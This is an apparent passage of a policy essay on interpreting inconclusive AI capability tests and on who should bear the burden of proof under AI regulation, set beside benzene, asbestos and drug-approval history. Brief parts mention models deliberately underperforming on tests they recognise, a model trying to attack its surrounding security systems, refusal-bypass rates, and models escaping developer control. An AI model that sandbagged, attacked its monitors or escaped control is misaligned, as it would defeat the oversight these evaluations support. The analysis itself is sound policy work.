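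**Weak elicitation.** Testers may not draw out a model's best performance. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model an evaluator who arranges tests on a scale and records the highest one that the AI system passes. Better elicitation can raise that result, so the result is only a minimum for the system's ability.

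**Unrepresentative tasks.** Many tests substitute a narrow task for the danger, such as persuading somebody to donate $20 to charity, an example from Duvenaud's *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024). Duvenaud says that a model not being dangerous under a wide variety of conditions is "a really hard claim to support". Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 questions from real users and found that the benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. However, those were mostly ordinary users, and the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble these questions.

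A test that finds no dangerous capability covers a model only with the tools and methods available on the day, so better software around the model or a little more training can make the result out of date. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Even at the time, ten failures by an earlier model would have supported only the claim that its success rate was below about 26 percent.

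Finally, a model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose, and running more of the same test does not fix this.

### "You did not try hard enough"

A test that finds no dangerous capability shows only that the model failed with the effort the testers made. A critic can always name something they left out, such as better prompts, more computing time or extra training on the task. If the testers add it and the model still fails, the critic can name something else, so no number of failures can settle the objection. A developer can't dismiss it as stalling, because it is often right.

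One answer is to fix in advance how much effort testers put into eliciting capabilities. Anthropic's original 2023 policy mentioned using 1 percent of computing power for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger stricter measures well before it became dangerous. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped both figures in October 2024, along with its commitment to tests specified in advance. The company said that specific methods can become outdated, that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the science could not yet predict how large the buffer should be. Since then, Anthropic's testers have had to match the effort expected of potential attackers.

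This is a better target because an attacker is not bound by the developer's budget, but it is harder to know when the testers have reached it, since people can disagree about what an attacker would spend. A fixed budget settles that disagreement, but testing may stop too early. A threshold set in advance also prevents disputes, because nobody can reinterpret a score after seeing it, but it is only as good as the test behind it. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has published a tool that stops an evaluation once the estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves computing power, but a precise result from a badly chosen test is still misleading.

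As a more informative check, Kaur suggests using the same method on a model known to have the capability. Suppose a team of skilled testers succeeds in 90 percent of its campaigns against dangerous models and 10 percent of those against acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 requests to match this for a harm with a rate of 0.1 percent. If the team instead succeeds in 85 percent of its campaigns against acceptable models, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Hundreds of prompts in one campaign still count as one trial, because the testers base each prompt on the last answer.

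Once testers have used such a check to show that their method usually works, a critic can no longer reasonably just ask them to try harder, and should explain why the method would fail on this model. The check is less useful if no comparable model with the capability exists, or if the new model behaves differently under test. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed on them.

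### Safeguards once danger is shown, or until it is ruled out

Companies also need a rule for inconclusive tests. They can add safeguards only if someone has shown that a model is dangerous, or they can add them unless someone has ruled out the danger. Under the first rule, a developer with weak tests avoids the cost of safeguards. The second rule gives the developer a reason to test well, because it has to pay for safeguards when its tests are too weak to rule out the danger.

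The demand to try harder also does less damage under the "ruled out" rule, as long as the developer may release the model with safeguards while the argument continues. The critic's further objections then keep the safeguards in place but don't prevent the release. However, safeguards also block some legitimate work. OpenAI warns users that its extra checks can interrupt defensive security work and even tasks unrelated to security.

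In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI acted before they had proof of danger. That year's version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to rely on its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. In May, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that it could. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that by December OpenAI was planning as though every new model might reach "High" in cybersecurity. Its best model's score on one hacking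 exercise had risen from 27 to 76 percent in about three months.

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, has no single rule:

| Danger | What triggers action | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | The ability to help people with basic technical training significantly | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | It is "plausible" that the model could do it | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
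| Automated AI research | Anthropic determines that the model has crossed the threshold | Pursue security, monitoring and alignment goals |

For the weapons in the first row, Anthropic intends to keep the safeguards whatever the next test finds. The sabotage rule is close to a "ruled out" rule, because plausibility is enough to trigger it. For automated research, someone has to show that the threshold has been crossed, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define. Even after that is shown, the company commits only to pursuing goals that are not hard commitments, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

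Anthropic had already partly addressed this weakness when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. Ruling out the research threshold was becoming harder and more subjective, so Anthropic promised to report on the sabotage risk of every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Its current policy also recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety. But if Anthropic lacks such an argument, it promises to delay its own work only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

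OpenAI said in May 2026 that its Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had called it not much of a commitment because it left questions open about the level of assurance. But OpenAI did act before it had proof that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have spent those weeks under weaker controls.

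### When the proof arrived

Outside testers took longer to reach the same conclusion about Astra. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on a weakly defended network and said it could not be sure that the model could attack well-defended systems. In September, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that this ability "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

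On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described successful attacks on a stronger simulated company network, in which the institute had included no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

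The formula for clean results also applies when every attempt succeeds. Twelve successes in 12 independent attempts support, at 95 percent confidence, a success rate above about 78 percent on this network, which is enough to show that the ability was reliable. Twelve failures would still have left room for a success rate of up to about 22 percent. Irregular's result doesn't contradict this, since it used different targets and its failures didn't rule out that Astra could break into some hardened systems.

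Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A sceptic can therefore question how far the result generalises to a real company. These objections don't put the basic ability in doubt, especially as OpenAI's own tests had already found attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

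The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its result is evidence of the models' capabilities, but not of what the public can get them to do. By then OpenAI had stopped disputing the capability and was arguing that its safeguards were good enough. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen those safeguards, and planned to restrict access to the most advanced cyber functions. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that, for a similar reason, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up.

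A claim that safeguards will hold is also a claim that something will not happen, so the statistics of clean results apply to it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker with ten tries would get past them at least once about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers of monitoring behind the refusals, so this is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed.

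OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI does not say how many tests it ran. Zero attempts in 20 tests would support only a rate below about 14 percent, while zero in 2,995 would support a rate below 0.1 percent.

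## What happens when government must prove danger, and when companies must prove safety?

The AI companies that restricted their own models in 2025 and 2026 also wrote the rules for those restrictions, and they can rewrite them. Legislators who write a law must decide whether officials have to show a model is dangerous before restricting it, or whether the developer has to show it is safe before releasing it. Legislators have tried both arrangements with workplace chemicals, asbestos and medicines, and researchers have measured some of the results.

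### Ten years for benzene, forty-five for asbestos

Benzene, an industrial solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1977 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued an emergency order to cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. A court blocked the order before it took effect, so OSHA issued a permanent rule in February 1978. OSHA reasoned that because nobody had established a safe dose of a carcinogen, the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly manage. The oil industry challenged the rule in court.

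In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the US Supreme Court struck down the rule. Justice Stevens's leading opinion put the burden on OSHA to show that long-term exposure at the old limit "more likely than not" posed a significant risk. OSHA did not have to prove that any particular worker would die. Stevens thought a reasonable person might well call a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, so an agency could meet the standard by being slightly more than 50 percent sure of a 0.1 percent risk of death.

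OSHA supplied the missing calculation in 1987. It estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million throughout a career would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, roughly 95 times the risk in Stevens's example. OSHA then set the limit of 1 part per million that it had wanted ten years earlier.

The old limit stayed in force throughout. Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative Assessment of Lives Lost Due to Delay in the Regulation of Occupational Exposure to Benzene*, estimated that exposure above the stricter limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 deaths from leukaemia. OSHA had estimated the running cost of its rule at about $34 million a year, so nine and a half years of delay saved employers about $320 million. They could also postpone buying $266 million of equipment.

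Regulating asbestos took longer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work on a ban in 1979, assembled a record of about 45,000 pages and banned nearly all asbestos products in 1989. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act listed seven kinds of restriction and allowed the EPA to address an unreasonable risk only by the "least burdensome" means. The court held that the EPA should have compared the costs and benefits of these restrictions, starting with the mildest, before it chose a ban.

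Some of the court's objections were reasonable. The EPA itself estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. The court also faulted the EPA for ignoring evidence that some substitutes for asbestos were dangerous. It said the EPA had to respond once somebody produced credible evidence against a likely substitute, but did not have to study every conceivable one. Gordon and colleagues' model treats exceptions in the same way, since an exception counts only when the challenger supports it.

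The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under this power for the next 25 years. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. The delay probably did less harm than its length suggests, because fear of lawsuits and other regulations had already cut American asbestos use by more than 99 percent from its peak in 1973.

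### When the company has to go first

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to submit safety tests before selling a new medicine. Until 1962, however, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was thin. For more than a year she repeatedly declared the application incomplete, and each resubmission restarted the FDA's 60-day review period, while Merrell complained to her superiors. Thalidomide taken in pregnancy turned out to cause severe birth defects, eventually in more than 10,000 children worldwide, and Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962. One of Kelsey's main worries had been nerve damage, so her case shows that a challenger can be right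 to hold out even when she hasn't identified the worst danger.

Later that year Congress reversed the default outcome. A company now needs the FDA's explicit approval and must provide evidence that its drug is safe and substantial evidence that it works.

The change had drawbacks. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year in 1951–62 and only about 16 in 1963–70, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But innovation was slowing elsewhere too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where controls were looser. American regulation can therefore account for at most a factor of two.

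The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale. Makers of old and new drugs had the same burden of proof, but only the old drugs could be sold during review. The review of old drugs began in 1966 and moved so slowly that in 1972 a federal court ordered the FDA to follow a timetable. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 of these products and found 1,051, nearly a third, ineffective.

In 1992 Congress kept the burden of proof the same but let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for target dates for its reviews. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to medicines saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the loss from drugs that turned out to be unsafe was no more than 56,000.

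But deadlines can make decisions worse. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a target date were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data.

In 2007, the European Union shifted the burden of proof for chemicals from the authorities to companies. Under the earlier rules, companies had to test new substances, but the authorities had to investigate the roughly 100,000 already on the market. They had selected only 141 of these for priority assessment. Companies therefore had a reason to keep using old, untested chemicals. The new regulation, REACH, has an article headed "No data, no market", which requires a company to register any substance it makes or imports in quantities of a tonne or more a year.

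Registration is mainly a burden of production. The European Chemicals Agency checks that a file is complete, and the company can normally go ahead if it hears nothing within three weeks. Companies had registered about 21,500 existing substances by the last deadline in 2018, fewer than the 30,000 the European Commission had expected. Some companies may have dropped useful chemicals to avoid paying for tests, or the forecast may have been too high. A German government institute found that about a third of the files it checked for high-volume chemicals did not meet the requirements. A company can sell a product on weak evidence if nobody has to judge that evidence first.

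### Who gains while everyone waits?

REACH puts a heavier burden on companies that use the most dangerous substances. They need an authorisation to use such a substance after a set date, but a company that applies early enough can keep using it until the Commission decides. For chromium trioxide, which manufacturers use to plate metal and which causes lung cancer, the date was September 2017. A group of companies applied in 2015 and received an authorisation only in December 2020, so they could use the chemical for more than three years after the date without having met their burden of persuasion. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of the authorisation but left it in force for up to another year.

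An agency can also restrict a product first and collect the evidence afterwards. The US Drug Enforcement Administration can ban a new recreational drug for two years, and extend the ban for a third, while it makes the case for a permanent ban.

| | Product stays in use during the dispute | Product stays off the market during the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Government must prove danger | Benzene and asbestos. Industry gains from delay. | Temporary drug bans. The agency gains from delay until the ban expires. |
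| Company must prove its case | Old medicines after 1962, chromium trioxide. The companies gain from delay. | New medicines. The applicant loses from delay, and its competitors gain. |

Who bears the burden of persuasion depends on the row of the table, while who gains from delay depends on the column. The burden still matters because it decides who pays for the research and who loses if the research is inconclusive. But if a legislator moves the burden to companies and leaves their products on sale, that change gives the companies no reason to resolve the dispute.

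### What AI laws already require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

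Nobody has to approve the report, and the law sets no maximum level of risk for a model. A developer could honestly report a high risk and release the model anyway, as long as its own framework allowed this. If the state believes a company has lied or broken its framework, the attorney general has to prove it in court, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. SB 53 therefore gives developers a burden of production and leaves the burden of persuasion with the state.

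The law is stricter on companies when an employee sues over punishment for reporting a danger. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, the company would only have to produce a lawful reason for the punishment.

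New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The final law takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

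If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". If the Commission has itself designated a model as risky, the developer can ask it to reconsider only after six months and only with new and detailed reasons, much as courts restrict challenges to final judgments.

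Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code requires a developer to assess its model's systemic risks and go ahead only if it judges them acceptable. The developer must send its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but it doesn't need the Commission's agreement first. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", which is less than proof of danger. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

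| Law | What the company must provide | To whom, and when | What happens to the model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework and a summary of its risk assessments | The public, by release | It stays available |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents | The public, by release | It stays available |
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Reasons for judging the risks acceptable | The AI Office, by release | It stays available unless the Commission intervenes |
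| EU Product Liability Directive | Relevant records, if an injured person has a plausible claim | A civil court, after harm | It stays available while the victim waits for compensation |

The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Suppose an AI system controls a family's boiler, and the boiler overheats and starts a fire that injures someone. The victim has to prove that the system was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. She may not know how the system works, and the manufacturer has the records.

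Under the directive, once the victim has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the manufacturer cooperates but the technology is so complicated that proof would still be excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

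A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. If the evidence leaves doubt about what science could have revealed, the defence fails.

These rules combine disclosure with a shift in the burden of proof, the two judicial remedies for unequal access to evidence. They work only after somebody has suffered harm, and only if the manufacturer can pay.

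### Four proposals in Washington

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main plans for regulating the most capable models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what must happen before a model is released.

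Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the **FRONTIER Act** in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The July version relied on independent verification organisations, private assessors licensed by the government. According to a summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each very large developer would have to hire one to judge whether the developer's precautions kept catastrophic risk acceptably low. The assessor could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

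The assessor would have to judge the developer's safety precautions, but the developer would not need approval for each release. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, sees it as an advantage that the Commerce Department would step in only for an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues point out that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

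How hard it would be to stop a model depends on how likely a harm must be to count as a "risk". The bill tracker PolicyRisk reports that the July bill covered risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of property damage above $1 billion. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which specifies timing but not probability. If a one percent chance of disaster is enough, the government could act on fairly weak evidence, but if the chance has to be better than even, it would have to show a probability about fifty times as high. In the benzene case, the Supreme Court did give a number, offering one in a thousand as an example of a significant risk.

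**The MONITOR Act**, Senator Adam Schiff's bill, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, so a model would stay unreleased while the dispute continued. Of the four, it is the closest to drug regulation. Its effect would depend heavily on what happened if the regulator failed to decide. Automatic approval after a fixed time would recreate the pre-1962 drug rule, which the FDA could get around only by declaring applications incomplete. If failure to decide counted as refusal, the regulator could block a model without explaining what was wrong with it.

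The **SAFE AI Act** is still a discussion draft, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Maloy says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

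The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, the government could halt a dangerous model but would lack most of the new tools for finding one.

**Anthropic's draft.** In October, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The model's risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.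 Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act.

This puts the burden of persuasion on the government. OSHA and the EPA could issue a rule first and defend it afterwards, and courts normally give some weight to an agency's judgment of the facts. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

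Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. If a judge took the instruction literally and gave no weight to the harm of wrongly leaving the model available, the formula for standards of proof would require certainty that the model is dangerous. Few judges would go that far, since they would already have found a risk of catastrophe, but the instruction encourages them to demand stronger proof.

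Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as it can with workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him saying that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", but that the standard for using it can't be so high that nobody does. Mowshowitz answers that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He adds that the workplace law Cimino had in mind already comes close to this, because a judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the employer. Such an order lasts at most five days, which limits how long the government can rely on an unproved accusation.

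| Proposal | What somebody must establish | Who decides | If nobody establishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | The model stays available |
| MONITOR Act | That the model qualifies for approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act draft | That the model meets government standards | The Commerce Department | The developer may not deploy the model |
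| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed kind | A federal judge | The model stays available |

Anthropic has said it will revise the parts of its draft that override state laws and has invited further discussion of the court procedure and the thresholds.

### Thirty days, or nineteen without an explanation

While Congress debates these proposals, the executive branch already has some control over releases. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers for up to 30 days to assess a new model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The arrangement is voluntary and, by the order's terms, creates no licensing requirement. On paper, then, neither side has a burden of persuasion, and a developer that disagrees with the government can still release its model.

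This looked less voluntary ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the order applied export-control law in an unprecedented way, because it covered mere use of a model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Anthropic responded by blocking the models for everyone, and that the government gave no public explanation.

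Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the voluntary reviews and the threat of such orders together amount to a licensing system in practice. The administration had not published the framework for those reviews, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A watchdog group has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

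The June order shows that the government can act within hours when it does not have to prove anything first. It also shows why employers accused of discrimination must give a clear and specific reason for their decisions. Without a public reason, other developers couldn't tell what would make their own models acceptable, and the public couldn't tell whether the order had addressed a real danger. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) makes a related criticism, that the executive order relies on broad discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

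Hashim and colleagues report that by December the administration had gone further, with a White House task force giving frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

### The case for making government prove danger

Opponents of strict rules often begin by warning of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing capture through "fear-mongering". If every developer had to prove safety, the largest companies could pay for the proof, but smaller rivals might not be able to.

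Legislators can reduce this problem by scaling duties to company size. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act's duties start at $50 million in revenue, and the heaviest start at $5 billion. Capture can also happen under weak rules. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who warned that the self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

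Lost benefits are a stronger argument, and Peltzman's count of missing drugs is the best-known evidence for it. After the June order, the policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer warned that unexplained interventions would "make companies slow-walk new models", according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. The harm from delay is easy to overlook, because patients who die waiting for a medicine don't know it would have saved them. AI models can also help people defend against attacks, so withholding one can reduce safety.

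A duty to prove safety can also let a regulator block a technology indefinitely. Regulators are blamed for disasters they allowed but rarely for benefits they prevented, so they have a reason to keep asking for more evidence. Drug reviewers at least know what an adequate trial looks like, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules depend on methods that don't exist yet. British operators can satisfy a regulator by showing that they have made a risk as low as reasonably practicable, but AI developers don't yet know how to show this convincingly.

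Sceptics add that the danger may not be real. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a leaked draft of an earlier executive order, which dismissed the basis of SB 53 as a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. This objection was more plausible in 2025, before models had broken into hardened networks in tests, but it is still a fair one to rules about dangers that nobody has yet observed.

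### The case for making companies prove safety

A government that has to prove danger needs evidence, and the developer usually has it. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". They asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, criticizes oversight for relying almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

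If developers hold evidence that the government can't see, that is a good reason to give them the burden of production, but it doesn't by itself justify giving them the burden of persuasion. If inspectors can see everything the developer sees, the government may be able to make its own case, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act is supposed to work. The argument for shifting the burden of persuasion to developers is strongest when inspectors' access is incomplete. Mowshowitz points out that, under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of inside information, and the government would still have to prove its case to a judge.

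The other main reason is that some harm is irreversible. OSHA could lower the benzene limit after ten years and protect every worker from then on, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work), because other people will have copies. Mowshowitz also worries about a permanent loss of human control, which no later judgment could repair. Product liability doesn't help much in such cases, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

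The size of the possible harm matters more here than general attitudes to caution. Suppose a model would bring its users $10 million in benefits each day, so a 30-day delay would cost $300 million. If a disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold in several of these laws and bills, the delay is worth its cost only if it lowers the probability of disaster by at least 30 percentage points. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, a reduction of 0.3 percentage points is enough.

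People who expect ordinary accidents can therefore reasonably oppose a delay that people who expect a catastrophe would accept. Both groups should ask what the regulator would learn in those 30 days, because a delay that produces neither evidence nor better safeguards hardly lowers the probability of harm.

Even a long review may be inconclusive for some models. Such a model would probably stay unreleased under the MONITOR Act, but it would stay on sale under Anthropic's draft.

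## Which rules withstand an opponent who never stops challenging?

Stalling is easy when an objection takes less time to raise than to answer. Suppose a developer claims that a model is safe to release, and a review of that claim lasts 90 working days. A challenger needs an hour to write an objection, and the developer needs an eight-hour day to answer it. If any objection is unanswered when the review ends, the developer may not release the model. All objections must arrive in the first 12 days, because otherwise a challenger could block the release by raising a single objection on the last afternoon.

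Ninety objections then block the release. The challenger can write them in 90 hours, or about eleven working days. The developer receives the first objection an hour into the review and answers one a day, so it would finish the last an hour too late. This holds whether or not the model is safe, and the challenger doesn't have to read the safety case closely. Hiring doesn't help the developer much. If it assigns a second person to answer objections for 90 days, the challenger can match that by adding a second person for about eleven working days.

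If the default is reversed, so that the developer may release the model unless the challenger has established a flaw by day 90, the developer can stall instead. It can respond to a sound objection with a long appendix that doesn't answer it. This works because of the same imbalance in effort. If an appendix takes an hour to generate and the challenger needs a day to see through it, 90 appendices will keep her busy until the review ends. And if the product is already on sale and the review has no deadline, the developer can just wait, as asbestos makers could while the EPA prepared its ban.

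### Six remedies

Under the original default, the developer loses if an objection is unanswered. If a rival company would gain $10 million from the delay, it would happily pay a charge of $1,000 per objection, or $90,000 for ninety objections. The charge would have to exceed $10 million / 90, or about $111,000 per objection, to make stalling unprofitable, and a university researcher with one sound objection could not afford that.

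A refundable deposit is fairer, because the researcher gets her money back if the reviewer agrees with her. But she has to put up $111,000 first, and if she is only 90 percent sure of convincing the reviewer, her expected loss is about $11,100, with nothing to gain. Charges could also rise with each objection. If the first costs $2,440, the second twice that and the third three times that, ninety objections cost about $10 million, while somebody who files early pays much less than $111,000. The rival can avoid the higher charges by filing under ninety names, unless each objection raises the price for everybody. If it does, an honest challenger who files last could pay about $220,000.

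Requiring the challenger to name the flaw changes how much work each side has to do. Suppose the challenger needs four hours instead of one to point to a step and explain what is wrong with it. The developer now knows where to look and needs two hours instead of eight to reply. Filling the developer's 90 days would then take 360 objections and 180 working days of the challenger's time, twice as much work as the developer does. These figures are invented, and a challenger with a good language model might need far less than four hours. The requirement also shuts out anyone who has good reason to think an argument is wrong but can't find the false step, as happened to Barnes in the debate about water pipes.

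With a quota of ten objections, the developer can answer everything in about ten days. If the quota applies to each person, though, nine people can still file ninety objections. If one quota covers everybody, a friend of the developer can use it up on trivial points before anyone else files. Either way, a challenger may discover the most serious flaw after spending her last objection. (Google DeepMind's word limits on critiques were a quota of a different kind.)

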